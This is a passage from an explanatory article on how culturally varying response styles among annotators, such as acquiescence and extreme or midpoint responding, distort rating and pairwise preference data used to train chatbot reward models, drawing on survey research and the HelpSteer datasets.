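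Japan is in much the same position in more recent commercial data. *When Difference Doesn't Mean Different* (Moss, 2018; third edition 2026), a paper for the polling company Ipsos, draws on customer surveys from mid-2020 to mid-2025 and on other Ipsos surveys. Japan came last for willingness to recommend a company, pride in one's employer and agreement that the world is changing too fast. But Moss now rejects generalisations about whole regions. Some Asian countries were among the highest scorers, Latin American countries were not uniformly high, and customers in English-speaking African countries tended to give higher scores than those in French-speaking ones.

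Japanese customers may also have higher expectations, and Moss concedes that expectations are hard to separate from response style. Response style does not always determine a country's ranking. Vietnam ranked near the top for pride in one's employer but near the bottom for agreement that the economy is rigged in favour of the rich.

### The answer format

In 2016, Smith and colleagues tested whether a response style carries over from one kind of question to another. They surveyed 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. Respondents rated 19 statements, about half of them reverse-worded, on a six-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". They also read 21 short portraits of people, such as a woman who likes doing things in her own original way, and rated how much the person described was like them. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz had designed the portrait format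 partly to avoid the problems of agree–disagree scales.

For each format, Smith and colleagues used a person's average answer as the index of acquiescence and the number of end-point answers as the index of extreme responding. The two formats correlated as follows:

| Response style | Between individuals | Between cultural groups |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Extreme responding | 0.53 | 0.83 |

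Groups that readily agreed with statements were hardly more likely than others to see themselves in the portraits, but groups that used the end points in one format nearly always did so in the other. The first result calls for some caution, because a high average on the portraits could mean that people share many of the values in them. Still, Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, also found that national differences in response style were not stable when the question format changed.

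Rating a chatbot's answer is a different format from rating statements or portraits, so a published ranking of countries by acquiescence shouldn't be expected to predict which annotators will be generous. A ranking by extreme responding is more likely to carry over to chatbot ratings, since that style has carried over between statements and portraits, and between ratings of fictional characters and of oneself.

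### Cultural explanations

Of the proposed explanations for acquiescence, collectivism has the most consistent support. People in collectivist societies put more weight on their place in a group and less on individual choice. Smith's 2004 comparison, Harzing's study and a 2014 study by He and colleagues all linked collectivism to higher acquiescence. *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles* (Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues, 2005) found the same link using about 18,000 questionnaires from employees in 19 nations. *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys* (Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues, 2009) found a typical correlation of −0.55 between acquiescence and individualism, the opposite of collectivism, across eight international surveys.

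Collectivism could lead people to agree because they want to keep the peace, are open to influence or like to resemble others. When the questions were statements, Smith and colleagues found higher acquiescence in groups that put harmony before self-expression, were more receptive to influence and valued similarity. Unexpectedly, the strongest predictor was a tendency to put one's own interests before commitment to others. Its standardised effect was 0.61, against 0.37 for harmony, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on politeness. When the questions were portraits, none of the three expected traits predicted acquiescence at the group level, and groups that valued self-reliance and consistency acquiesced more.

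National wealth is a serious alternative explanation. Van Dijk and colleagues found less acquiescence in affluent countries (a correlation of −0.48). In Fischer and colleagues' data, the overall acquiescence score correlated at −0.55 with a United Nations index of human development and at −0.63 with a measure of democracy. Fischer and colleagues speculate that high ratings are a form of compliance where people have fewer rights. Rich countries also tend to be more individualist and more democratic, so these influences are very hard to separate with data from a few dozen countries.

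Evidence that individualism increases extreme responding is mixed, though people who value having their own opinions might state them more strongly. Chen and colleagues found that more individualist students used more end points within Japan, Taiwan and the United States, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.24. But they measured individualism with the same seven-point scales, and most students answered on the individualist side, so a preference for end points would by itself have made students look more individualist. Between countries, Van Dijk and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.29), and several of the samples with the most extreme responding in the vignette study were African and Southeast Asian.

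Self-consistency has been a better predictor of extreme responding. In the 2016 study, people who saw themselves as the same in every situation gave more end-point answers in both formats, and so did groups that valued this consistency. An earlier study by He and colleagues found something similar in cultures that prize pride and an unchanging self. This is plausible, because people who value firm convictions may not want to moderate them on a form. The evidence for self-reliance is weaker. Self-reliant individuals clearly gave more extreme answers, and the abstract of the 2016 paper extends this to cultures that favour self-reliance, but the group-level effects in its results are too weak to distinguish from zero. Smith and colleagues also adjusted their personality measures for acquiescence but not for extreme responding, so some of the same circularity may remain.

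Mõttus and colleagues suggest that the differences may be explained by dialectical thinking, a readiness to accept contradiction and look for a middle way, which psychologists associate with East Asia. This would fit Hong Kong, South Korea and Japan, but not Changchun, which had the highest score, or Germany, which had one of the lowest. Their sample shared too few countries with existing data on dialectical thinking for them to test the idea.

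### The dispute over uncertainty avoidance

Studies disagree on whether acquiescence is higher or lower in countries with more uncertainty avoidance, which is a society's discomfort with ambiguity and preference for rules. It is one of the dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures. Smith's 2004 comparison linked higher acquiescence to values that favour uncertainty avoidance. Harzing also found a positive relationship, and Van Dijk and colleagues found a typical correlation of 0.37, but Johnson and colleagues found a negative relationship.

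The studies differ in several ways that might explain this. Johnson and colleagues used Hofstede's uncertainty-avoidance scores, while Smith used scores from a different project, which had surveyed people about their values. However, Van Dijk and colleagues also used Hofstede's scores and got a positive result. Johnson and colleagues measured acquiescence more strictly, counting people who agreed with both statements in a pair with opposite meanings. Van Dijk and colleagues also balanced positive and negative wording, though less strictly.

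The small number of countries is a likely remaining explanation. Johnson and colleagues had suitable pairs of statements for only 10 of their 19 countries, and they estimated the effects of four cultural dimensions and national wealth from those 10. One or two unusual countries could easily change the sign of the relationship between uncertainty avoidance and acquiescence. The subject of the question may also matter. In Smith's data, the relationship was positive for questions about people's own lives and negative for descriptions of others. An annotator who rates a chatbot's answer is describing neither, so uncertainty avoidance is not very useful for predicting annotators' acquiescence.

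Van Dijk and colleagues found a stronger link between extreme responding and uncertainty avoidance, with a correlation of 0.64. They reason that an end point of the scale is a clear answer, which should appeal to people who dislike ambiguity.

### Answering in English

Annotators who label English text often have to do so in a second language, and this may affect their ratings. Harzing's 2006 study found that English questionnaires drew more middle answers from non-native speakers than questionnaires in their own languages did. If everyone moves towards the middle, countries will look more alike than they are. A second study by Harzing and 26 collaborators in 2009 confirmed that differences between countries were smaller in the English version, but the reduction was very small and only a quarter of the comparisons showed a significant one. (The same study found that having people rank the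 options removed the differences in response style altogether.)

There are two main explanations for why people might answer differently in English than in their first language. One is cultural accommodation, meaning that people who answer in English may shift towards the habits they associate with English speakers. *Does Language Influence Response Styles?* tested this explanation in 14 countries. The other is a lack of confidence, since someone who isn't quite sure what a sentence means has good reason to avoid a strong answer. For a Japanese annotator, accommodation to American habits should produce more end-point answers, while uncertainty should produce fewer.

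More middle answers in English would therefore fit the second explanation better, at least for countries where people rarely use the end points. Another of Harzing's studies offers some indirect support. Participants who had learned more about differences between Australian and Chinese workplaces gave more extreme answers about which behaviour was typical of each country, probably because they were more confident.

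A shared English form certainly doesn't make everyone answer alike. In the 2016 study, these groups all completed the questionnaire in English:

| Cultural group | End-point answers out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 2.9 |
| Baganda, Uganda | 3.2 |
| Urban United Kingdom | 4.0 |
| Colorado, United States | 5.3 |
| Ashanti, Ghana | 6.5 |
| Damara, Namibia | 8.5 |

The Damara participants chose the end points of the scale nearly three times as often as the Singaporeans. The statements concerned beliefs about people and community life, so some of the gap may reflect stronger opinions. But an AI company whose annotators work in English from several countries should still expect large differences in scale use. Limited English could also make it harder for those annotators to understand the answers they are rating, which is a bigger problem than misunderstanding the form.

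### One rater and the national average

Even where countries clearly differ, most of the variation is between people in the same country. The table compares estimates from the three studies that report this breakdown. The last column converts each estimate into the chance that a random rater from a country one standard deviation above the average of all countries has a higher score than a random rater from an average country. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve. If the two countries did not differ, the chance would be 50%.

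| Study | Response style | Share of variation between countries or groups | Chance that the second rater scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mõttus and colleagues | Midpoint responding | 5.7% | 57% |
| Mõttus and colleagues | Extreme responding | 8.2% | 58% |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | Extreme responding | 11% | 60% |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | Acquiescence | 12% | 60% |
| Smith and colleagues | Acquiescence | 25% | 66% |
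| Smith and colleagues | Extreme responding | 26–28% | 66–67% |

Smith and colleagues report the highest estimates, but their study, unlike the vignette study, didn't hold the material constant, and it deliberately recruited contrasting groups within many countries. Van Dijk and colleagues' figures are averages over five topics, and the results varied widely by topic. Differences between countries accounted for 23% of the variation in acquiescence on questions about family life but only 4% on questions about government.

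In the vignette study, knowing a student's sample would reduce the typical error in guessing their extreme responding by only about 4%. Based on the table above, an American student would have a higher index than a Japanese student about 63% of the time. For the two samples that differ most, Changchun and Hong Kong, both in China, the figure is about 80%.

Other groups within a country can differ just as much. In the 2016 study, rural Peruvians averaged 6.9 end-point answers out of 19 and urban Peruvians averaged 1.7, although each group had only about 70 people, recruited through personal contacts. In Russia, people from the Caucasus averaged 6.1 and ethnic Russians 3.8. Harzing found that Malaysians of Chinese descent generally fell between Malays and respondents in China and Hong Kong.

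According to Henninger and Plieninger, people with more education and higher-status jobs tend to give fewer extreme answers, while findings on age and sex are inconsistent. For example, women used the end points more than men in the vignette study but less in the 2016 study. Annotators are unlikely to be typical of their country in education or occupation, so a national average from a general survey could be wrong even for the average annotator there.

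Small national differences in response style can still have large effects on averages. When Mõttus and colleagues adjusted each student's self-rated conscientiousness for response style, the adjusted scores correlated at 0.98 with the original ones. When they adjusted the averages of the 22 samples, the old and new rankings correlated at only 0.68, and Hong Kong moved up 11 places. Averaging cancelled out most of the differences between individual students, so a response style shared by a whole sample had a much larger relative effect.

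## How response style enters rating data

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to the same question, X with a quality of 0.9 and Y with a quality of 0.2. Four raters perceive both qualities correctly and differ only in their thresholds.

| Rater | Thresholds | Rating of X | Rating of Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Extreme | −0.8, −0.3, 0.3, 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
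| Acquiescent | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Midpoint | −2.5, −1, 1, 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

None of them rates Y above X, and none of them could. A rating on this scale is 1 plus the number of thresholds below the answer's quality. Every threshold below Y is also below X, so X must get at least as high a rating. One rater's style can hide the order of two answers but can't reverse it, as long as the thresholds stay put from one answer to the next. (Real raters also waver, so they sometimes reverse two close answers whatever their style.)

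Response style changes the gap between ratings. The same 0.7 difference in quality produces a gap of two points for the extreme rater, one point for the reference rater and zero for the other two, who have no threshold between 0.2 and 0.9.

### Different raters for each answer

The order can reverse if different people rate the two answers. If the midpoint rater scores X and the acquiescent rater scores Y, X gets 3 and Y gets 4, so Y, the worse answer, scores one point higher.

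There are 12 ways to give X to one of the four raters and Y to another. X wins in eight, Y wins in one and three are ties. Smaller differences in quality are easier to reverse. If Y's quality were 0.7, Y would win in three of the 12.

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) considers two raters who each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each rater's scale can be any function that gives better items higher scores. Wang and Shah proved that no fixed rule for choosing the better item from the two scores, including picking the higher-scored one, is guaranteed to beat a coin toss, but that a partly random rule is. This rule picks the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores, for example 75% for a gap of one point and 83% for a gap of two.

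The proof assumes that a rater never gives the same score to two items of different quality, which isn't true on a five-point scale. The midpoint rater gives both X and Y a 3, and the acquiescent rater gives both a 4. For these raters, the random rule is right 75% of the time under one assignment and 25% under the other, which averages to 50%, no better than a coin toss.

### Averaging several raters

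If all four raters score both answers, X averages 4.0 and Y averages 3.25. Averaging keeps the right order when the same people rate both answers, because none of them scores Y above X. The size of the gap still depends on who the raters are. Four extreme raters would put X ahead by two points, and four midpoint raters would produce a tie.

If a rater added the same number of points to every rating, the gap between X's and Y's ratings would not change. Acquiescence only approximates this uniform shift. The acquiescent rater's thresholds are 0.5 lower than the reference rater's, which raises about half of all ratings by one point and leaves the rest unchanged. In this example, it raises Y's rating but not X's.

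If different people rate X and Y, averaging helps as long as raters are assigned at random. With enough raters, the averages will approach 4.0 and 3.25. But if all of X's raters have the midpoint style and all of Y's are acquiescent, the averages will be 3 and 4 however many raters there are. Van Vlimmeren and colleagues describe the same problem in surveys, where two countries with equally traditional family values can get different averages because people in one agree more readily.

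### Turning ratings into pairs

Developers can convert ratings into pairwise labels by comparing each rater's two ratings, which here gives two votes for X and two ties. If they compare the average ratings instead, X wins, but two points of its three-point lead in total score come from the extreme rater.

Dropping the ties might seem harmless. To see what it does over many answers, suppose that quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The four raters would then produce these results:

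| Rater | Answers rated 4 or 5 | Answers rated 5 | Pairs that tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 31% | 7% | 27% |
| Extreme | 38% | 21% | 20% |
| Acquiescent | 50% | 16% | 28% |
| Midpoint | 16% | 0.6% | 51% |

Out of 100 pairs each, 80 of the extreme rater's would remain but only 49 of the midpoint rater's. This wastes data but does no other harm if everyone has the same taste in answers. If tastes differ, the midpoint rater's taste counts for less. And if most midpoint raters live in one country, that country loses influence over the dataset, although nobody intended this.

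Wang and colleagues tried building preference pairs from ratings for HelpSteer2-Preference, but found the results disappointing for training Bradley–Terry models. They suspect that people who rate answers one at a time have different expectations from people who compare them. Some tied ratings concealed a preference, and the opposite error also occurred, with 7.4% of pairs showing no overall preference although their helpfulness ratings differed by at least a point. These results don't show how many ties came from response style, because a five-point scale produces ties for every rater.

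### Cutting at a fixed score

Some datasets need a list of good answers rather than pairs, and an easy way to make one is to keep every answer rated 4 or higher. Only each rater's threshold between 3 and 4 then matters. This threshold is 0.5 for the reference rater, 0.3 for the extreme rater, 0 for the acquiescent rater and 1 for the midpoint rater. All but the midpoint rater would keep X, and only the acquiescent rater would keep Y. If the midpoint rater judged X and the acquiescent rater judged Y, the list would include the worse answer and leave out the better one.

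Changing the passing score changes which rater looks most generous. The acquiescent rater passes the most answers when the passing score is 4, but the extreme rater passes the most when it is 5.

When a rating is compared with a fixed cutoff rather than with another rating, response style doesn't cancel out, even if one person rates everything. If the same panel rates every answer and the cutoff applies to the panel's average, the panel's style affects how many answers pass, but it can't make a worse answer pass while a better one fails.

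### Filtering out disagreement

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) filtered its ratings much as HelpSteer2-Preference filtered its labels. It kept the three closest ratings of each answer, on a scale from 0 to 4, and dropped the answer if even those differed by more than two points on helpfulness. This and other checks, including the removal of annotators who consistently disagreed with everyone else, excluded about half of all annotations.

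In a slide presentation, Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer rated 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The plain average is 0.8, while the three closest ratings average 0. Using the three closest ratings seems sensible here, because a 4 among zeros is much more likely to be a mistake or a real difference of opinion than a response style. The four raters in the earlier example never differ by more than two points on any answer, so a two-point limit would not correct for styles like theirs.

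Keeping only the three closest ratings can change how two answers compare. Suppose that three acquiescent raters and two reference raters score both answers. All five give X a 4, and Y gets 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. Before filtering, X leads by 4 to 3.6. After filtering, Y keeps only its three 4s, and the answers tie. With three reference raters and two acquiescent ones, Y averages 3.4 before filtering and 3 after. The filter replaces a mixture of styles with the majority's style, so it could raise agreement within each language while making ratings less comparable between languages.

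If the filter chooses the three ratings separately for each answer, it can also keep different raters for X and Y. In the original panel of four, Y's three closest ratings are the 3s from the reference, extreme and midpoint raters, while X's must include the acquiescent rater's 4.

Filtering and better guidelines raised agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2 from 0.465 to 0.791, where 1 is perfect, but high agreement doesn't show that raters are using the scale properly. In *Rating the Raters*, nine AI models rated hate speech. Their agreement on a question about violence was 0.758, but the thresholds between its five options were out of order, which suggests that the options didn't work as successive steps. Human raters can have the same problem. A question about genocide in the hate speech dataset had already been cut from five options to two because the original thresholds worked badly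 for people.

### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, raters from every group judge the same answers. In a nested design, each group judges a different set of answers, so a group's high average could come from generous raters or good answers.

The best evidence on how much response style matters comes from research on machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked errors as major or minor. Three people rated every translation, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by sampling from the ratings. They then checked how often a repeat study ranked the translation systems in the same order, counting only differences that were statistically significant in the first study.

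For English to German, this happened about twice as often when one person rated every system's translation of a given document as when there was no such rule. Giving each rater an equal number of translations from every system, but of different documents, also helped, though generally less. It evens out a rater's general harshness but not, for example, strict views on legal prose. With a fixed budget, rating many documents once worked better than rating half as many twice. These raters were experienced professionals, so less careful crowd annotators might well need more ratings per item.

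*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) extended the same rule. The same three annotators judged each translation in all three formats it compared, so a difference between formats could not come from a change of raters.

Having every rater judge every answer is much harder with several languages, because few people can judge answers in all of them. If each language has its own raters, the effects of response style and language can't be separated using the ratings alone. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, which covered 14 languages, each with its own team of professional translators. They had every team also rate the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences on the same five-point scale. If a team rated these pairs 0.2 too high on average, for example, the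 researchers subtracted 0.2 from its other scores.

| Team | Into English, raw | Into English, adjusted | From English, raw | From English, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.94 | 4.64 | 4.95 | 4.66 |
| Slovenian | 4.88 | 4.47 | 4.93 | 4.52 |
| Bulgarian | 3.70 | 4.19 | 4.07 | 4.56 |

The adjustments imply that the Slovenian team rated the shared sentences 0.9 points higher than the Bulgarian team did. This difference accounts for Slovenian's entire lead in the translations from English, which scored 0.86 points higher in Slovenian than in Bulgarian before the adjustment and slightly lower after it.

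The adjusted scores may be wrong, because people may be stricter with their own language than with pairs of English sentences. Licht and colleagues had no true scores to check against, but the adjustment raised the scores' correlation with an automatic measure of translation quality from 0.80 to 0.85. The differences may also have come from individual translators rather than national habits. Still, a gap of 0.9 on a five-point scale is large enough to ruin a comparison between languages.

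*No Language Left Behind* (2022), a large translation project, also had all its evaluators rate a shared set of sentences. The hate speech dataset did something similar within a single language. Its 11,143 annotators could not each rate all 50,070 comments, but 70 of the comments got more than 200 ratings each, which helped put all the annotators on one scale.

### Who rated what in the HelpSteer datasets

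NVIDIA's public HelpSteer datasets handle response style differently. HelpSteer (2023) used about 200 annotators in the United States and had one person rate each answer, so that person's style was not averaged with anyone else's. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators, also in the United States, and each annotator rated both answers to a prompt, one after the other. Wang and colleagues chose this design to keep the two scores consistent, and it is also the best protection against response style.

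In HelpSteer2, the same annotators rated all the answers to a given prompt, but different prompts mostly had different annotators. A 4 on one prompt and a 3 on another may therefore come from people with quite different thresholds for each score. All the annotators lived in one country, so the dataset can't show differences between countries.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied annotators for the general, science and coding prompts, and the company Translated supplied those for 13 languages other than English. Three to five people compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. The labels are graded pairwise comparisons rather than ratings, but the same problem of assignment arises.

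Overall preferences in the multilingual part cluster near 0, while those in the other three parts peak near −2 and 2. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have encouraged firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so produced answers of more similar quality. The table compares the four parts with the older HelpSteer2-Preference.

| Data | Annotators from | Main source of prompts | Annotators in the US | Standard deviation of preferences |
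|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | WildChat | 57% | 2.04 |
| Science | Scale AI | WildChat | 59% | 2.06 |
| Coding | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 25% | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | 6% | 1.70 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 100% | 1.72 |

No single explanation fits every row. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose preferences cluster near 0. Annotators gave firmer judgments on the coding prompts than on the multilingual ones, though both sets of prompts came from the same source. A national habit of using the end points doesn't explain the differences either, since the all-American dataset is one of the two mildest. Several causes may have combined, or Scale AI may have changed its instructions between projects. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed both companies' annotators, or annotators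 from several countries, to judge some of the same pairs.

The filter also explains part of the clustering near 0. Annotators could not choose 0, so an overall 0 means that they disagreed about which answer was better. If they disagreed mildly, with labels of −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to 0. If they disagreed strongly, with labels of −2, −2 and 2, the filter removes the pair because the labels are more than two points apart. The filter therefore tends to remove disagreements within a group that uses strong labels, while those within a group that uses mild labels stay in the dataset as zeros. Wang and colleagues also excluded the zeros from training, so a pair with three annotators reached the reward model only if all three preferred the same answer.

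Outsiders can't investigate much further with the public files. According to the dataset card for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, each preference entry has a subject area, a language, the conversation, two answers, an overall preference and up to three individual preferences with reasons. The card lists no annotator identifier or country. HelpSteer2's entries also lack both, since they consist of a prompt, an answer and five scores. Without an identifier, outsiders can't work out how often a particular annotator uses the end points of the scale.

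HelpSteer3-Preference reports annotators' locations only as percentages for each part of the dataset. These percentages are rough because the list includes Britain under both GB and UK, and Greece under both GR and EL. Language is a poor substitute for country. Chinese accounts for 30% of the multilingual prompts, and annotators in mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong all worked on that part of the dataset. Treating Chinese-language annotators as one group could therefore hide a difference as large as the one between Hong Kong and Changchun in the vignette study.

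## Pairwise choices: what they remove and what they keep

The midpoint rater in the earlier example gave both X and Y a 3, even though X was better. If the form had asked which answer was better, all four raters would have chosen X. Their thresholds differ, but choosing between two answers doesn't use them.

### What cancels

Suppose an acquiescent rater sees every answer as better than it is by the same amount, c. If q is the quality of an answer, the rater compares A with B by taking the difference

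(q(A) + c) − (q(B) + c) = q(A) − q(B).

However large c is, it cancels out in a pairwise choice because the person judging applies the same c to both answers. This is true even if a different person judges each pair. With ratings, c cancels out only when the same person rates both answers.

Extreme and midpoint responding stretch or squeeze the scale without changing the order of the answers. If h is any increasing function and q(A) is greater than q(B), then h(q(A)) is greater than h(q(B)), so the rater still picks A. Real raters waver, but the argument still works if the wavering comes before the stretching or squeezing. If a rater first squeezes the qualities together and then makes random slips of the usual size, the slips will reverse more choices, so a squeezed scale can make a rater less consistent. A constant c added to both qualities cancels in either case.

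The practical benefit is hard to predict, since acquiescence did not carry over between formats in Smith and colleagues' 2016 survey. The cancellation also removes information that a developer might want, because a pairwise label doesn't show whether both answers were bad. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all.

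Some pairwise forms also let annotators mark both answers as bad, so differences in how severely people judge affect the data again. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference could mark that neither answer was valid, and Wang and colleagues removed any pair that received even one such mark, so one severe annotator could exclude a pair that everyone else found acceptable. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, divides ties into "both good" and "both bad", and a severe annotator and a generous one could easily disagree about which to choose.

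### Ranking and rating in 16 countries

*Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) tested whether ranking makes answers easier to compare across countries than rating does. First, 1,965 undergraduates in 16 countries rated the importance of 18 features of a job, such as high earnings or friendly colleagues, on a five-point scale. A few years later, 1,714 MBA students in the same countries rated 29 features on a seven-point scale. The MBA students also read short scenarios about problems at work, such as a manager's superior making a technical mistake in front of clients, and ranked the best three solutions from a list.

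The table compares the two rating scales, using only questionnaires in students' native languages. The F-value is the ratio of the variation between countries to the variation within them, so a lower value means countries differed less.

| Measure | Five-point scale | Seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint answers | 21.2% | 13.2% |
| End-point answers | 28.2% | 23.2% |
| Net acquiescence | 57.6% | 56.9% |
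| F-value, midpoint responding | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| F-value, extreme responding | 11.0 | 6.3 |
| F-value, acquiescence | 15.4 | 11.1 |

The longer scale reduced the differences between countries, most of all for midpoint responding. The paper gives the fall for extreme responding as 57%, but its F-values imply 43%. Part of the change in the percentages is arithmetic, because someone answering at random would choose an end point 40% of the time on a five-point scale and 29% of the time on a seven-point one. Relative to those rates, the students on the longer scale used the end points more. The two scales were also given to different students, with partly different questions.

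Harzing and colleagues did not measure response styles in the rankings, because they considered that ranking removes them "by definition". For the four styles they studied, this has to be true because of how the rankings were scored. A student's top choice got 3 points, the next got 2, the third got 1 and the rest got 0. Every student therefore gave out the same set of scores, so nobody could agree more than others or use the extremes more.

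Other response habits can still affect rankings. Students could favour solutions near the top of the list, or choose almost at random if they didn't understand the scenario. Harzing and colleagues expected near-random choices in English questionnaires, which would make countries look more alike. Compared with native-language questionnaires, English ones reduced the measured differences between countries by 46% for five-point ratings, 32% for seven-point ratings and 31% for rankings. The reduction was significant for about 70% of the rated items, and the figure of a quarter mentioned earlier applies only to the ranked solutions.

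They then tested which format grouped countries more like the clusters in GLOBE, a large study of national cultures. For this they used the MBA students' rankings and seven-point ratings, and added four more countries. The rankings put the United States, Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom in one tight cluster, and the Latin American countries in another with Portugal. The ratings scattered both groups. The table shows how far some countries were from the United States, on a scale where 0 is the smallest distance between any two countries and 1 is the largest.

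| Country | Distance by ranking | Distance by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Canada | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| United Kingdom | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Malaysia | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Thailand | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Turkey | 0.58 | 0.11 |

Canada and Ireland stayed close to the United States in both formats but, oddly, the ratings put Malaysia closer still. Harzing and colleagues attribute this to response style, since Americans had shown much higher acquiescence than northern and western Europeans in earlier work. This is plausible but, as they acknowledge, the students rated job features and ranked solutions to management problems, and countries could easily resemble each other on one subject and not the other. They also judged the match with GLOBE by looking at cluster diagrams rather than calculating it. Subtracting each country's average rating before clustering would have been a useful check,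 because most of the strange clusters should have disappeared if acquiescence had caused them.

### Forced choice in personality tests

Psychologists have long used forced choice to prevent acquiescence in personality tests. A person sees two statements, perhaps one about being organised and one about being sociable, and picks the one that fits better. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares note in *Ordinal Factor Analysis of Graded-Preference Questionnaire Data* (2018) that nobody can agree with everything in this format. But a choice between two statements has only two possible outcomes, while rating both on a five-point scale has 25. Test-takers also dislike the format, and one complained that "it forced a choice between equally ranked options".

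Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, gave 558 psychology students in Madrid the same 60 statements as ratings and as forced choices. Ratings uncorrected for acquiescence or social desirability had the weakest evidence of validity. Forced choice and statistically corrected ratings each did better on some tests, but the forced-choice scores were considerably less reliable. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, also found in simulations that forced-choice scores were too unreliable in most realistic conditions. When all the statements were worded in the same direction, the scores still partly showed which traits were strongest within a person rather than how that person compared with others.

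That last problem is serious for an employer choosing between applicants, but less so for a developer, who wants to compare answers rather than annotators. The loss of information matters to both. To remedy it, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares propose graded choices, with options such as "slightly more" and "much more". In their example, these gave results similar to ordinary ratings. But graded choices need thresholds, which can differ from person to person.

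### One model for the remaining habits

Suppose an annotator sees answer A first and answer B second, and chooses a label from 1 (B is much better) to 5 (A is much better), with 3 meaning "about the same". Let d be the reward difference, r(A) − r(B). For an annotator in group g,

P(label is k or higher) = σ(a_g·d + b_g − κ_gk).

Here a_g is the group's decisiveness, or how strongly its labels respond to a difference in reward. A positive b_g means the group favors whichever answer comes first. The thresholds κ_gk determine how readily the group calls a tie or says "much better". Cattelan reviews the standard version of this model, and letting a and b vary by group is a small extension.

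The thresholds for B have to mirror those for A. Otherwise, adding the same number to b and to every threshold would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so no amount of data could separate a position preference from lopsided thresholds.

In the following table, A is better by d = 1 for everyone. The reference group has a = 1, b = 0 and thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. Each other group differs from it in one habit.

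| Group | A much better | A slightly better | About the same | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 27% | 35% | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| Favours the first answer (b = 0.5) | 38% | 35% | 15% | 9% | 3% |
| Calls ties readily (inner thresholds ±1.2) | 27% | 18% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Says "much better" readily (outer thresholds ±1) | 50% | 12% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Less decisive (a = 0.5) | 18% | 32% | 23% | 19% | 8% |

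The group that readily says "much better" picks A and B exactly as often as the reference group does. This habit affects a reward model only if developers use the strength of the label, either in the loss or to select pairs. The other three habits change how often annotators choose A over B.

Extreme responding carried over between the two formats in Smith and colleagues' survey, so it may well carry over to "much better" too, but this is a guess. Wording can also move the thresholds. Harzing and colleagues cite a study in which people rated the intensity of "good" and "very good" at 74 and 87 in English, but rated the equivalent Japanese words at 91 and 101. "Slightly better" could be just as hard to translate. Instructions can move the thresholds too. Aya annotators were told in their guidelines to use ties "sparingly", which should push the two inner thresholds closer together.

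### Two models of ties

With three options (A, tie and B), a = 1 and b = 0, the graded model becomes the one that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind it. People can't perceive very small differences, so they call a tie when the perceived difference is below some threshold α:

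P(A wins) = σ(d − α) and P(B wins) = σ(−d − α),

with the remaining probability going to a tie. Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different principle, that allowing ties shouldn't change the odds of A against B. It gives

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν·e^(−d/2)) and P(tie) = 2ν·e^(−d/2) × P(A wins),

where ν controls how common ties are. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, show that this is the same as a decision in two steps. The rater decides whether to name a winner at all, and if so, picks A with the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability σ(d).

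When developers drop ties, the effect on the reward depends on which model describes how people call them. Suppose that people call a tie half the time when two answers are equally good, and that answer A is better than answer B by 2. The Rao–Kupper model predicts that A wins 71% of the time and B 4%, so A wins 94% of the remaining choices once ties are dropped. Davidson's model predicts 53% and 7%, so A wins 88% of the remaining choices, the same share as if ties had not been allowed. A country's readiness to call ties therefore reduces the usable data but doesn't distort the reward if people behave as Davidson assumed. If they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, dropping ties exaggerates the difference between the answers, especially for groups that call more ties.

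Developers can also count a tie as half a vote for each answer. The next table shows the reward gap that a Bradley–Terry model would estimate from two of the groups above when the true gap is 1.

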